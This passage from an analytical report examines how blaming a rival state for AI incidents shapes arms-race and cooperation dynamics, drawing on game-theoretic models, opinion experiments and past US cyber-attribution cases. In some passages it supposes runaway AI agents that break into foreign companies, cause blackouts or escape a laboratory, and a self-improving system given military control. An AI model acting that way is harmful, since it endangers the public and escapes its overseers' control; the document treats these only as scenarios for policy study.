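The simple game assumes that the rival's behavior, described by q, doesn't depend on what the rival expects the accuser to do. A real rival forms its own estimate of what the accuser will do, partly from public news, and can act on it.

Suppose the rival has the same payoffs and its estimate also starts at 0.3. The accuser imposes export controls and announces a crash programme. The rival's estimate rises above 0.4, so it races. Officials in the accusing country then see the rival racing, as they predicted, and may never learn that it played no part in the blackout. In this security dilemma, both governments wanted limits, and each made a sensible decision given what it believed.

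Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the classic account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He considers two states that each choose whether to cooperate, often in a stag hunt, an assurance game in which hunters who trust each other catch a stag and a hunter who doesn't settles for a rabbit. He argued that cooperation becomes more likely when its benefits are larger, when being exploited does less harm and when each side expects the other to cooperate. These correspond to a higher b, a lower s and a lower q. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and the two look alike from outside. AI meets the second condition, since an agent that finds holes in software can help to patch them or to break in. Jervis's argument is informal and draws on historical cases, so it gives the direction of each effect but not its size.

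Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung apply the dilemma to the United States and China in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two governments may disagree about who is ahead. They also think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American accusation meant to counter a Chinese race could start one.

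Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, modelled a crisis in which a threatened state can arm, find new allies or strike first, as well as back down or stand firm. In this model, diplomatic statements can change what each side believes about the other's intentions, even when making them requires no sacrifice. But an accused state sometimes gives ground, as China did, at least on paper, in its 2015 cyber agreement with the United States.

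Andrew Kydd, another American political scientist, asked how states escape from mistrust. In the reassurance game of *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), each of two states is either trustworthy, meaning that it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other, or untrustworthy. Neither knows which type the other is. They play two rounds, the second more important than the first, and a state can make a concession in the first round. The concession reassures only if an untrustworthy state would lose too much by faking it, and it must be small enough for a trustworthy state to risk.

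After an AI incident, an innocent government could make such a concession by opening the agent's logs to the accuser's investigators. But the logs might also reveal how the government's best systems work, so an innocent government could refuse for the same reason as a guilty one.

Kydd also found that states which learn rationally from evidence are more likely to end up with correct beliefs about each other than false ones. Mistrust can therefore be correct, since some rivals really are hostile. But he assumes that governments weigh the evidence fairly and that each state's character stays the same.

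Reassurance about advanced AI may be harder still. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Breaking a promise that would seriously harm a country today might do it little harm once AI had made it far stronger. Its leaders could also change, or their aims could change once dominance was within reach. Patell and Guest think reassurance becomes more feasible when adversaries doubt that such dominance is possible. They also cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A government that thinks this way could mistake the actions of a company's runaway agent for those of the state.

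### Monitoring a rival that might never stop

The closest published match to the simple game is an economics paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). It models two firms, though Fudenberg and Koh note that the players could be countries. Both firms keep advancing a technology that may destroy everything they have, and each decides when to stop for good. Each firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. Either firm may also be a "crazy type" that never stops, and trust means a firm's belief that its rival is rational.

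This model has the same kind of threshold. A firm will stop at an agreed date if its trust, meaning the probability that its rival is rational, is high enough to outweigh the loss from stopping alone. With low trust, both firms race until disaster. With intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race until disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever shrinks quickly as trust grows. In the main numerical example, where news takes two units of time to arrive on average, trust is low below about 9 per cent and high above about 17 per cent. These figures are so low because a disaster would arrive after about one unit of time if either firm carried on.

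Evidence that a rival is reckless or implacable would push a government down through these zones. Verification, which was the remedy in the simple game, can make things worse here. If each firm can quickly learn whether the other has stopped, each is tempted to wait for the other, and then neither stops on the agreed date. At about 8 per cent trust, the agreement fails when the average delay is cut below 2.3 units, and cooperation becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.6. An inspection system that shortens the delay only partway could therefore be worse than a slow one, at least for rivals with so little trust.

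*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a simpler result for two firms that can either race or advance at an agreed slower pace. Racing together is always an equilibrium. If the risk of disaster is high enough, keeping to the slower pace is also an equilibrium, however long it takes to detect cheating. If the risk is low enough, the firms won't keep to the slower pace, however quickly cheating is detected. Both models assume that the danger is the same for everyone and that firms know how large it is, which is what governments dispute after an incident.

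### Retaliating against the likeliest suspect

The models so far concern limits, but governments also have to decide whether to punish. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies how uncertain evidence affects that decision. In its model, one defender faces several possible attackers, at most one of whom gets a chance to strike. The defender then sees an imperfect signal, which may miss an attack, raise a false alarm or point to the wrong culprit, and chooses whom to retaliate against. It benefits from punishing the guilty and loses from punishing the innocent. If the loss from punishing an innocent suspect is set at 1, the defender retaliates when the benefit is greater than the probability that the suspect is innocent.

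When one possible attacker becomes more aggressive, others can become more likely to attack too. Suppose two possible attackers would leave identical traces, and ignore false alarms. If each would attack 20 per cent of the time when it had the chance, the defender would blame each with 50 per cent confidence after an attack. If one would instead attack 60 per cent of the time, suspicion of it would rise to 75 per cent and suspicion of the other would fall to 25 per cent. The less aggressive attacker would then run less risk of punishment, so it would attack more often. Baliga and colleagues describe such attackers as hiding behind the most suspect one. When their model let attackers imitate one another, the more aggressive ones were more likely to be imitated.

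If Washington expects China to be behind any serious AI attack, other states and criminals have more reason to attack and to leave evidence that points to China. The same is true if Beijing expects the United States to be behind such attacks. Baliga and colleagues also mention that American officials sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi in response to the 1998 intrusions, which turned out to be the work of teenagers.

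Better attribution usually strengthens deterrence, but it can also weaken it. Suppose there are 100 attacks, the evidence makes one suspect 80 per cent likely to be guilty of each, and the defender retaliates when guilt is at least 70 per cent likely. It punishes the suspect in all 100 cases, including the 80 in which the suspect is guilty. A new forensic method then makes the suspect's guilt certain in 50 cases and 60 per cent likely in the other 50. The defender now retaliates only in the 50 certain cases, so the suspect escapes punishment for 30 of the 80 attacks it committed. It is no longer punished for attacks it didn't commit, which is a gain, but attacking has become safer.

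Baliga and colleagues found that a defender does better if it can commit to a policy in advance, and that the best policy may be to retaliate less after especially ambiguous attacks. Governments under public pressure may find this difficult. The model leaves out much of what makes AI incidents hard. It assumes that somebody chooses every attack, so it cannot represent an AI agent that breaks into a foreign company by itself, and it gives the defender no way to offer limits to anyone. It explains how suspicion affects deterrence but does not cover cooperation.

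### Warnings that look like tricks

A government can raise b for its rival, as well as for itself, by convincing the rival that the technology is dangerous. The obvious way is to share evidence from an incident. But a rival that would fall behind if it slowed down has good reason to question why the other government wants it to worry.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) addresses this problem by modeling two competing AI laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each laboratory decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. In the model, laboratories that fear losing their place in the race may set too high a threshold of risk for acting, so that even compelling warnings lead to no joint action. A laboratory can also undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing it selectively to make a danger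 look more severe. A warning is most credible when the laboratory receiving it is close to being able to check it itself.

If the same holds for governments, a country will struggle to convince a rival that an incident reveals a shared hazard unless both can test the claim. Chinese officials might dismiss an American report on a rogue agent as an attempt to slow China down, and American officials might dismiss a Chinese report in the same way. Giving the other side's scientists enough detail to reproduce the failure in their own models would help, though it could also teach them something about how to build better ones. The players here are companies. The problem could be milder between governments, whose spies may already know the truth, or it could equally be worse, since governments fear more than lost sales.

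### Finding out how strong the rival is

An investigation that traces an AI agent to a rival also reveals something about what the rival's AI can do. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines whether such knowledge makes a race safer. In its model, two states differ in research capability, and each chooses how much to invest in safety. Investing in safety slows a state down, but luck also affects who wins. The winner uses the technology, and the less it invested in safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms both states. The paper compares cases in which capabilities are unknown, known only to each state itself, and public.

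When states learn how close they are in a race, they compete less if the gap is large, because the result is nearly settled, but cut back on safety to get ahead if it is small. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of these positions is on balance safer than private knowledge, except when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. The effect of an incident therefore depends much on what it reveals about each side's position. If an attack showed that a rival thought to be two years behind was level, it could lead even officials who did not take it as a sign of hostility to race faster.

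The model includes enmity, which is how much a state loses when its rival wins safely. In the version where neither state knows its own capability, doubling enmity halves the safety that each chooses, unless they were already at the maximum. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that unfolds over time, with two states that learn as they go and can wait until a technology is safer. Most of the factors it studies can either raise or lower the risk of disaster, but enmity can only raise it or leave it unchanged. The danger is greatest when a capable state is somewhat behind and highly hostile, since it can still win by cutting corners on safety.

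Foreign blame can thus lead to a dangerous race in a second way, separate from expected cheating. In the simple game, an accusation raises q. If it also makes officials dread the rival's victory more, it raises s, which lowers the threshold. With b at 4, an increase in s from 6 to 10 would lower the threshold from 0.4 to 0.29. A government that still put the chance of the rival racing at 0.3 would then give up on limits.

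## Why leaders and publics blame foreigners, and what experiments find

A government that follows Bayes' rule becomes more suspicious of a rival only as far as the evidence justifies. Real officials and voters may go further, for at least three reasons. People may see intent more readily in an enemy's act than in a friend's. Leaders may blame foreigners to distract from their own failures. Companies and government agencies may promote whichever explanation helps their sales or budgets. An AI incident could trigger all three at once, but the predictions of these explanations differ, and researchers have tested some much better than others.

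### Seeing intent in an enemy's act

Suppose a British laboratory's AI agent causes a blackout in the United States, and a month later a Chinese laboratory's agent causes an identical one. Many Americans would probably assume the first was a mistake and wonder whether the second was an attack. Later signs of goodwill may not ease that suspicion, because people can interpret them to fit what they already believe. In the 1960s the political scientist Ole Holsti studied the public statements of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s. When Soviet behaviour became friendlier, Dulles attributed it to weakness and kept his low opinion of the Soviet government.

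If this process matters, people should judge a rival more harshly than an ally on the same evidence. If they judged the two alike once they knew how strong the evidence was, that would count against the idea.

*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (Jardine, Porter and Shandler, 2024) asked 2,025 Americans to compare pairs of hypothetical cyberattacks on the United States and choose whether to retaliate, and against whom. Intelligence sources might, for example, be 70 per cent certain that China was responsible for one attack and 40 per cent certain that the United Kingdom was responsible for the other. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, but participants gave rivals the benefit of the doubt less often than they gave it to allies. At 50 per cent certainty, people leaned more towards retaliating against China than against England, according to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty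 Amid Cyberattacks* (2024). Whether the suspect was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

This looks like a bias, because a figure of 50 per cent should already include any suspicion based on China's record. But treating the two countries differently could be reasonable, because an attack by a rival is more likely to be one of a series, and punishing it may therefore prevent more harm.

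People also give some weight to an enemy's denial, though less than to a friend's. In September 2022, 954 Americans read a fictional report that ships resembling Iranian naval vessels had sunk two American oil tankers. Some read that Iran admitted the attack, and others that it denied it. Compared with the admission, the denial lowered support for escalation by nearly 14 points on a 100-point scale. When 477 other people read the same story about Qatar, which has better relations with the United States, the effect was about 50 percent larger. Another 492 people read a version about Iran that added satellite images and other strong evidence, and the effect was less than a quarter as large as in the first Iran version.

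Anger may also make people in a country that has been attacked more certain about who did it than people elsewhere who have the same information. An experiment about a terrorist attack gave this idea some support. If so, an American accusation after an AI incident could convince Americans but leave other governments doubtful.

All these respondents were judging deliberate attacks. They had to decide who was responsible and how to respond, but not whether a rival's apparent accident was deliberate. For many AI incidents, that last question is more important.

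### Pointing abroad to avoid blame

Leaders whose own regulators approved a dangerous AI system have a reason to call its failure sabotage. If leaders often act on it, they should accuse foreigners more when they have a failure of their own to hide, even when the evidence of sabotage is equally strong. Finding that they accuse rivals just as often when nobody at home is blaming them would count against this idea.

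In March 2020, nine days after President Trump called COVID-19 the "Chinese Virus", researchers tested whether the label deflected blame from the federal government. They gave 1,200 Americans a message about the spread of the disease that used either the label or the ordinary name, then asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how much the government deserved blame for the outbreak. The label did not deflect blame, as the average rating was about 49 with the ordinary name and 50 with the label. Among conservatives, whom the researchers had expected to respond most, blame rose from about 28 to 32, though chance could explain the increase.

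The experiment changed only one phrase, which is a weak treatment, and many participants had probably heard the label already, so it casts only some doubt on whether blaming foreigners protects a government. It can't show how often leaders try it, because a leader might keep using a tactic that fails.

After an AI incident such as a blackout, blaming a foreign attacker could backfire, since voters may ask why the government left the power grid open to attack. A leader with something to hide might prefer to call the blackout an accident nobody could have foreseen. Leaders trying to avoid blame could therefore favour either explanation, depending on which failure would embarrass them more.

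### Explanations that suit budgets and products

A military cyber command that wants more money has a reason to stress foreign attackers, while a company that tests AI systems for safety has a reason to stress flaws that every laboratory shares. If interests drive organisations' explanations of incidents, those explanations should change when the interests do. If organisations regularly gave explanations that lost them money or damaged their reputation, as OpenAI did when it admitted the Hugging Face breach, that would be evidence against the idea.

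Researchers cannot easily experiment with intelligence agencies' budgets, so most of the evidence is examples, which are hard to interpret. Dean Ball's warning about an agent escaping from a Chinese laboratory served the interests of OpenAI, which competes with Chinese open-weight models, but Ball may simply have believed it.

The experiment in *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2022) varied who endorsed a claim about the source of a cyberattack. Both Democrats and Republicans responded much more favourably to independent experts than to the intelligence agencies, which have an interest in who is blamed. An agency may therefore struggle to promote its own account if outside experts can examine the evidence and disagree.

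In the first days after an incident, though, outsiders may have little evidence to examine. *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty* (2018) argues that doubt about the culprit makes it harder for the public to understand a threat and judge its government's response. Organisations with something to sell would probably have the most influence during this period.

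### How sure people want to be before they retaliate

Americans seem fairly restrained in their reactions to cyberattacks. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, writing for Good Authority, described an experiment in which almost 1,100 Americans read about attacks on critical infrastructure that differed in method and severity. When a cyberattack killed thousands of people, 42 per cent supported retaliatory airstrikes, compared with 55 per cent when a conventional attack did the same damage and 62 per cent when a nuclear attack did. Kreps and Schneider suggested that people may be unable to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, or may realise that its source is harder to identify.

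The pattern was similar after a real intrusion in 2020, when Russian spies got into American government agencies through SolarWinds software. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* describes a survey in which 42 per cent of Americans preferred offensive retaliation, digital or physical, and another 42 per cent preferred sanctions. More than two-thirds would have wanted offensive retaliation if Russia had sponsored an in-person theft of large amounts of personal data. Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *SolarWinds Hack* reports that at least seven in ten people across party lines supported more sanctions, while 48 per cent of Democrats and 46 per cent of Republicans supported retaliatory cyberattacks. In another survey experiment, described in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), only 18 per cent of 800 respondents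 chose to escalate with offensive cyber operations, and about 52 per cent chose to de-escalate.

An AI incident that looked like an ordinary hack might therefore cause less anger at the suspected country than the thesis implies. An incident that crashed cars or set factories on fire might cause more, because people could see the damage.

Researchers disagree about whether the scale of an attack affects support for retaliation. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans supported retaliation in kind and would go further as casualties and economic damage grew. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, found high support for retaliation whatever the scale. Covertness, meaning late discovery and doubt about the culprit, mattered most in their experiment and lowered support for retaliation even after physical attacks.

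Jardine and colleagues estimated that officials had to be about 60 per cent sure of the culprit to win public support for a response, though the figure varied with the suspect's identity. An investigator whose only clue was a Chinese open-weight model would probably be much less sure than that. Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, found more support for retaliation when Democratic and Republican politicians agreed on who was responsible.

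The 2023 experiment by Leal and Musgrave also included attackers from inside the United States. People wanted harsher retaliation against state agencies and terrorist groups than against individuals or civilian hackers, but they judged domestic and international attacks in broadly similar ways. That counts against the idea that Americans punish foreigners simply for being foreign. The kind of attacker may matter more than whether the attacker is foreign.

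Retaliation is also a different response from racing or joint limits. Someone could want sanctions on China for a cyberattack and still want an agreement with China on AI, but none of these experiments let participants choose both.

### Blaming China for a virus

Experiments on COVID-19 come closer to testing the thesis, because they varied the explanation of where a shared danger came from and then asked about policy. *Framing the Origins of COVID-19* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2020) surveyed 1,071 Americans in the spring of 2020. One group read nothing. The others read a short article saying that the virus had passed naturally from animals to people, that it had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, or that scientists were debating the two explanations. The averages below are on scales from 1 to 7 and are calculated from the paper's regression results.

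| Article | Belief in a laboratory origin | Support for penalising China | Support for research on animal coronaviruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Natural origin | 3.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Laboratory origin | 3.8 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Both explanations | 3.7 | 4.3 | 5.3 |

In line with the thesis, people who read the laboratory story were a little keener to punish China and a little less keen on research that might help prevent the next outbreak. Chance could explain the differences from the group that read nothing. Readers of the laboratory story differed from readers of the natural one by about 0.4 points on each policy, which is harder to dismiss as chance but still modest.

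The link between belief and policy was much stronger. Each extra point of belief in a laboratory origin went with 0.63 points more support for penalties. But Bolsen and colleagues could randomly assign only the articles, not the beliefs, so people who already disliked China may have both believed the story and wanted the penalties. The laboratory story also mentioned both poor safety measures and research on biological weapons, so the experiment can't show whether people would forgive a foreign accident more easily than a foreign attack.

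Readers of the laboratory story also rated the need for masks, handwashing and distancing 0.26 points lower. If blaming a rival for AI incidents has a similar effect, it might make people less interested in protecting themselves from the technology.

Antinyan, Bassetti and colleagues (2024), in *Narratives and opinion polarization*, ran a similar experiment in May 2020. Their laboratory story, which blamed human error and scientific misconduct in China, raised the average probability that Americans gave to a laboratory accident from 21 to 33 per cent. It did not change average opinion on foreign trade, climate change or science, but it pushed people in Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning states further apart on trade and climate. The story of a natural origin, which blamed no one, increased average trust in science and support for protecting the climate. The researchers did not ask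 participants about cooperation on pandemics.

More people may blame a foreign country than want to punish it. YouGov found that 79 per cent of Republicans and half of Democrats thought China's handling of the virus had led to the pandemic, but only 40 per cent of Americans wanted to punish China for it, and 30 per cent were against doing so. In another American survey, people who held the Chinese government solely responsible for the outbreak in the United States were more likely to support military confrontation, economic sanctions or higher tariffs in disputes over trade and the South China Sea. This correlation held after the researcher allowed for how nationalistic and hawkish people were, but it does not show that blame caused the support.

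### Imagining a Chinese AI breakthrough

Few experiments have dealt directly with AI. In a 2025 pilot, 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of an online forum estimated how likely the United States and China were to cooperate on AI in the next hundred years. About half first imagined being the American president. In the scenario, a Chinese AI system had begun to improve itself rapidly, and China intended to give the system control of its military within days or weeks. The president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate military strike, and these participants had to decide whether to order it.

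| Form of cooperation | Estimate without the scenario | Estimate after the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| A jointly monitored international project for most AI research | 13% | 20% |

Participants who imagined a sudden Chinese lead gave higher estimates of cooperation, which appears to contradict the thesis. But 38 per cent of those who read the scenario, or about eight people, also ordered the strike.

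The sample is too small to settle much. With about 21 people in each group, two people answering 73 per cent instead of 10 would raise the average by six points, which is the whole difference on the pause. The combined result had a p-value of 0.04, so differences this large would arise by chance about one time in 25 if the scenario had no effect. Forum readers have also usually thought about AI risk far more than other voters. Finally, participants gave their expectations, which may differ from what they wanted, since someone could predict a treaty because they expect a terrible war first.

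Nobody seems to have run an experiment that varies the source of an AI disaster. RAND's crisis exercise came closest, but its players considered several suspects in turn, and RAND did not randomly assign different suspects to different groups.

A proper test could show all participants a news report of the same blackout, with 40 deaths, and vary two details at random. The AI agent would belong to an American, British or Chinese laboratory, and investigators would conclude that it had acted on orders, through its operators' carelessness, or because of an unnoticed flaw, making nine versions in all. Participants would then rate export controls, faster American development and joint limits with China separately, since they might want more than one. They would also estimate how dangerous AI is and how likely China is to keep an agreement, which would show whether blame changes policy preferences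 by reducing trust, as the assurance game predicts.

If the thesis is right about public opinion, support for joint limits should be lowest when China ordered the attack and much higher when a Chinese laboratory had an accident. If a Chinese accident increased support for racing as much as a Chinese attack did, the country would matter more than the intent. If support for joint limits hardly varied between versions, that would be evidence against this part of the thesis.

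Researchers would need about 390 people for each version, or roughly 3,500 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 40 and 50 per cent support. *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States* notes that enforcement and other countries' participation can strongly affect support for international cooperation, so the description of the limits should explain how inspectors would catch cheating. Chinese participants would need their own version, because nearly all the people in the existing experiments were American.

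### From opinion to policy

Even a clear result would only show what ordinary people want, and leaders may do something else. Sometimes, though, public opinion does influence them. Members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force in a hypothetical crisis when researchers told them the public favoured it. Hedgecock and Sukin cite research suggesting that public support for a conflict can encourage a government to fight, and that opposition can restrain it.

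Leaders also shape opinion, partly because they choose which intelligence to release. If voters want to be about 60 per cent sure who the attacker is before backing retaliation, officials who favour it can publish evidence against the suspect, and those who oppose it can stress the doubts. Party loyalty limits how well this works. In the 2022 experiments by Leal and Musgrave, Democrats seemed to withhold support for retribution because the proposal came from Trump, even though they judged independent experts' claims about the attacker much as Republicans did.

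A government can also decide to do nothing. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility under construction in Syria, the Syrian government did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. When China halted rare earth exports to press Japan to release a detained fishing captain, the Japanese government did not directly accuse China. Both governments could tell who was responsible, but retaliation would have been difficult and might have made matters worse. Kreps and Schneider add that in crisis war games, American decision-makers were more likely to ignore a cyberattack than to respond with military force.

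Public opinion probably constrains leaders less on AI policy than on war. Voters notice airstrikes, but few follow export licences or laboratory budgets, so a president could tighten controls on China with little public demand for it. Joint limits are more exposed to public anger. A treaty setting such limits would need approval from two-thirds of the US Senate, so 34 senators facing angry voters could block it.

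## What governments did after attributing cyberattacks

Governments have blamed each other for cyberattacks often enough that there is a record of how they responded. It is only a partial test of the thesis, because it covers attacks and spying but hardly any accidents.

### Naming a culprit is a choice

A government that knows who hacked it can tell the public, complain privately to the government responsible, or keep quiet. Egloff and Max Smeets list several reasons for going public. A government may want to mark some kinds of hacking as unacceptable, deter the attacker or prepare the ground for sanctions. It may also want to rally its allies, force the attacker to replace exposed tools, or demonstrate its intelligence agencies' abilities before the next budget. Publicity can also improve defences. Anne Neuberger, then head of cybersecurity at America's National Security Agency (NSA), said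 that network managers fixed a flaw faster once they knew that a foreign intelligence service was exploiting it.

Governments also have good reasons to stay silent. An accusation reveals to the attacker what the accuser can see, and the attacker may then abandon the systems the accuser was watching. Ordinary spying is awkward to condemn because most governments do it, even to their allies. A public accusation can also deepen hostility and commit the accuser to a confrontation it would later prefer to drop.

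On 13 April 2018, Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a car near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into its network. The Dutch government could decide to publish its evidence more easily than most governments could. Publication would reveal little, since most of the evidence came from the men's luggage and equipment. The government still waited until 4 October, which gave it time to coordinate with Britain and other countries.

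The effect of naming attackers is unclear. Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University study of nine hacking groups, which found that exposure interrupted the groups' operations but did not deter them from similar ones later.

The public record is also a skewed sample. Rupp (2024) points out in *Striking the Right Balance* that states usually accuse their adversaries. Russia and China now make such accusations as well. If penalties tend to follow accusations, one reason may be that governments rarely accuse states they would be reluctant to punish.

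### Eight cases compared

The table covers eight cases in which the United States was a victim. The delay runs from the first public news of the attack to the first formal American accusation.

| Case | Harm | Blamed by Washington | Delay | Main measures | Talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | Leaked data, wrecked computers | North Korea | 25 days | Sanctions | None |
| Commercial hacking, to 2015 | Stolen trade secrets | Chinese military officers | Years | Criminal charges, threatened sanctions | Pledge in September 2015 |
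| Personnel records, 2015 | 21.5 million records stolen | Nobody, formally | No accusation | No announced penalty | Indirect |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion worldwide | Russian military | Nearly 8 months | Sanctions, later charges | None on the attack |
| SolarWinds, 2020–21 | Spying on federal agencies | Russian foreign intelligence | 4 months | Sanctions, expulsions | Summit in June 2021 |
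| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Fuel shortages | Criminals in Russia | 3 days | New pipeline rules | Talks, then arrests |
| Volt Typhoon, 2023 | Hidden access to infrastructure | Hackers sponsored by China | Same day | Clean-up of infected routers | Private complaints |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | Spying on phone networks | Hackers linked to China | About a month | Limited sanctions | Overtaken by trade talks |

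The size of the harm is a poor guide to how a government will respond. In 2015 intruders took the personnel records of 21.5 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, including background checks on people with access to secrets. The director of national intelligence called China the leading suspect, but *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017) notes that the US government never formally accused it. American spies would have taken equivalent Chinese records if they could. In 2014, by contrast, prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers over thefts from six American organisations, because Washington regarded stealing for commercial advantage as illegitimate.

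After the Sony attack, by contrast, the US government moved quickly against a country with which it had few ties to lose. The attackers destroyed data at the film studio and leaked employees' emails shortly before the studio was due to release a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. The FBI blamed North Korea on 19 December 2014. North Korea denied it and offered a joint investigation. The United States rejected the offer and imposed sanctions on 2 January 2015.

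Russian military hackers spread malware called NotPetya through Ukrainian accounting software in June 2017. The malware wiped computers at companies around the world, including some in Russia and the shipping firm Maersk. The Ukrainian government blamed Russia within days. According to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, seven countries jointly blamed Russia in February 2018. The United States imposed sanctions a month later.

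On 15 April 2021 the US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the SolarWinds hack, imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. The service had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software and used it to enter at least nine federal agencies. Because the accusation and the penalties came on the same day, it is hard to say that the accusation caused the penalties, since officials who had already decided to punish Russia would have needed to give a reason.

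The United States and Russia also continued diplomacy after the accusation. President Biden had proposed a summit to President Putin two days before announcing the sanctions. Russia then expelled ten American diplomats, but the two presidents still met in June.

### How China came to sign a pledge in 2015

The best-known agreement to follow an accusation concerned the theft of trade secrets. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant traced years of such theft to a Chinese military unit. President Obama prepared to raise the matter with President Xi at a summit that June, but Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying weakened his position. In May 2014 American prosecutors unsealed charges against five Chinese military officers. Egloff and Smeets say this happened during preparations for a presidential summit and sped up the discussions on hacking.

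In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from their thefts. By late summer, news reports suggested he was about to use it against Chinese firms, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. According to Segal and Laskai, Beijing sent a senior Communist Party official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015) cites media reports suggesting that China also arrested a handful of hackers at American urging before the visit.

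On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. They also promised a hotline and regular high-level talks on cybercrime, according to the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). The hotline would have been close to an incident channel. Three weeks later Obama had not used the sanctions order against anyone.

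Both countries made the pledge, but it required little of the United States. Obama said at the same news conference that his government did not engage in this kind of theft. Joint limits on AI would be harder to agree on, because both countries would have to stop doing something they wanted to keep doing.

China also avoided admitting responsibility. In December 2015 its state news agency said an inquiry had found that criminals stole the American personnel records. This account let both governments discuss the case without calling it a Chinese state operation.

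### Why the intrusions fell

Chinese hacking of foreign companies appeared to fall sharply. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, examined 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It identified 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. Segal and Laskai put the monthly number of active intrusions at sixty in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. A Reuters article in Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), reported a fall of 90 per cent in two years.

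These figures cover only the intrusions FireEye detected, so the count would also fall if hackers had become better at hiding. The monthly figures count every intrusion active in a given month, so one that lasted ten months would be counted ten times. Many intrusions must have lasted a long time, because there were only 262 over about 40 months, yet sixty were active in many of those months. Part of the fall may therefore reflect victims removing intruders sooner.

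The timing is a stronger reason to doubt that the pledge caused the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents spoke. FireEye thought a further drop just before Xi's visit might have been meant to avoid embarrassing him. The decline therefore has at least three possible explanations.

MIT Technology Review reported that some in the Obama administration saw the decline in Chinese hacking as proof that American pressure had worked. The timing fits this explanation fairly well, since the United States charged five Chinese officers in May 2014 and the decline began within weeks. But one might have expected Chinese leaders to respond to the first criminal charges by protecting their hackers, and none of the officers ever faced trial.

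FireEye attributed much of the decline in Chinese hacking to changes inside China. Xi was centralising control of the armed forces and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private gain, probably including military hackers who stole trade secrets on the side. Segal and Laskai mention the creation of the Strategic Support Force, which brought military hackers under one command. But the force was founded on 31 December 2015, after most of the decline, so it can't have been what started it. Xi's anti-corruption campaign began earlier and is a more likely cause.

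Goldsmith (2016), in *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts*, combines the two explanations. He argues that the United States, by exposing the thefts, showed China's leaders what their own hackers were doing and helped Xi bring them under control. On this view, attribution worked less as a threat than as useful information for a rival. Goldsmith came to this view after being sceptical of the agreement, but nobody outside the Chinese government can easily check what Xi knew.

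The third explanation is that the theft continued out of sight. Segal and Laskai suggest that China may have moved the work from military hackers, who were easier to detect, to more skilful ones at the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service, and that it "just intended to stop getting caught". Unnamed officials had told the Washington Post something similar, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Cipher Brief reported that many observers expected the change to be temporary, partly because China had never admitted the earlier thefts and so had little to lose by breaking its promise.

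These explanations can all be partly true. The evidence suggests that accusations and threatened sanctions helped produce a signed promise, but that detected hacking had already started to decline, either in response to the earlier charges or for other reasons. There is little evidence that the promise itself caused most of the decline.

### How the pledge wore out

The agreement was hard to enforce because the two governments could disagree about what counted as a breach. FireEye, for example, found Chinese groups collecting files on navigation software, which is useful to both armies and companies. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) described a grey zone in the pledge, and Mussington (2015), in *The Missing Compliance Framework in the 2015 U.S.–China Cybersecurity Agreement*, had already criticised the lack of a framework for judging compliance. In assurance-game terms, the presidents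 had agreed on restraint without doing much to reduce what each side would lose if the other cheated.

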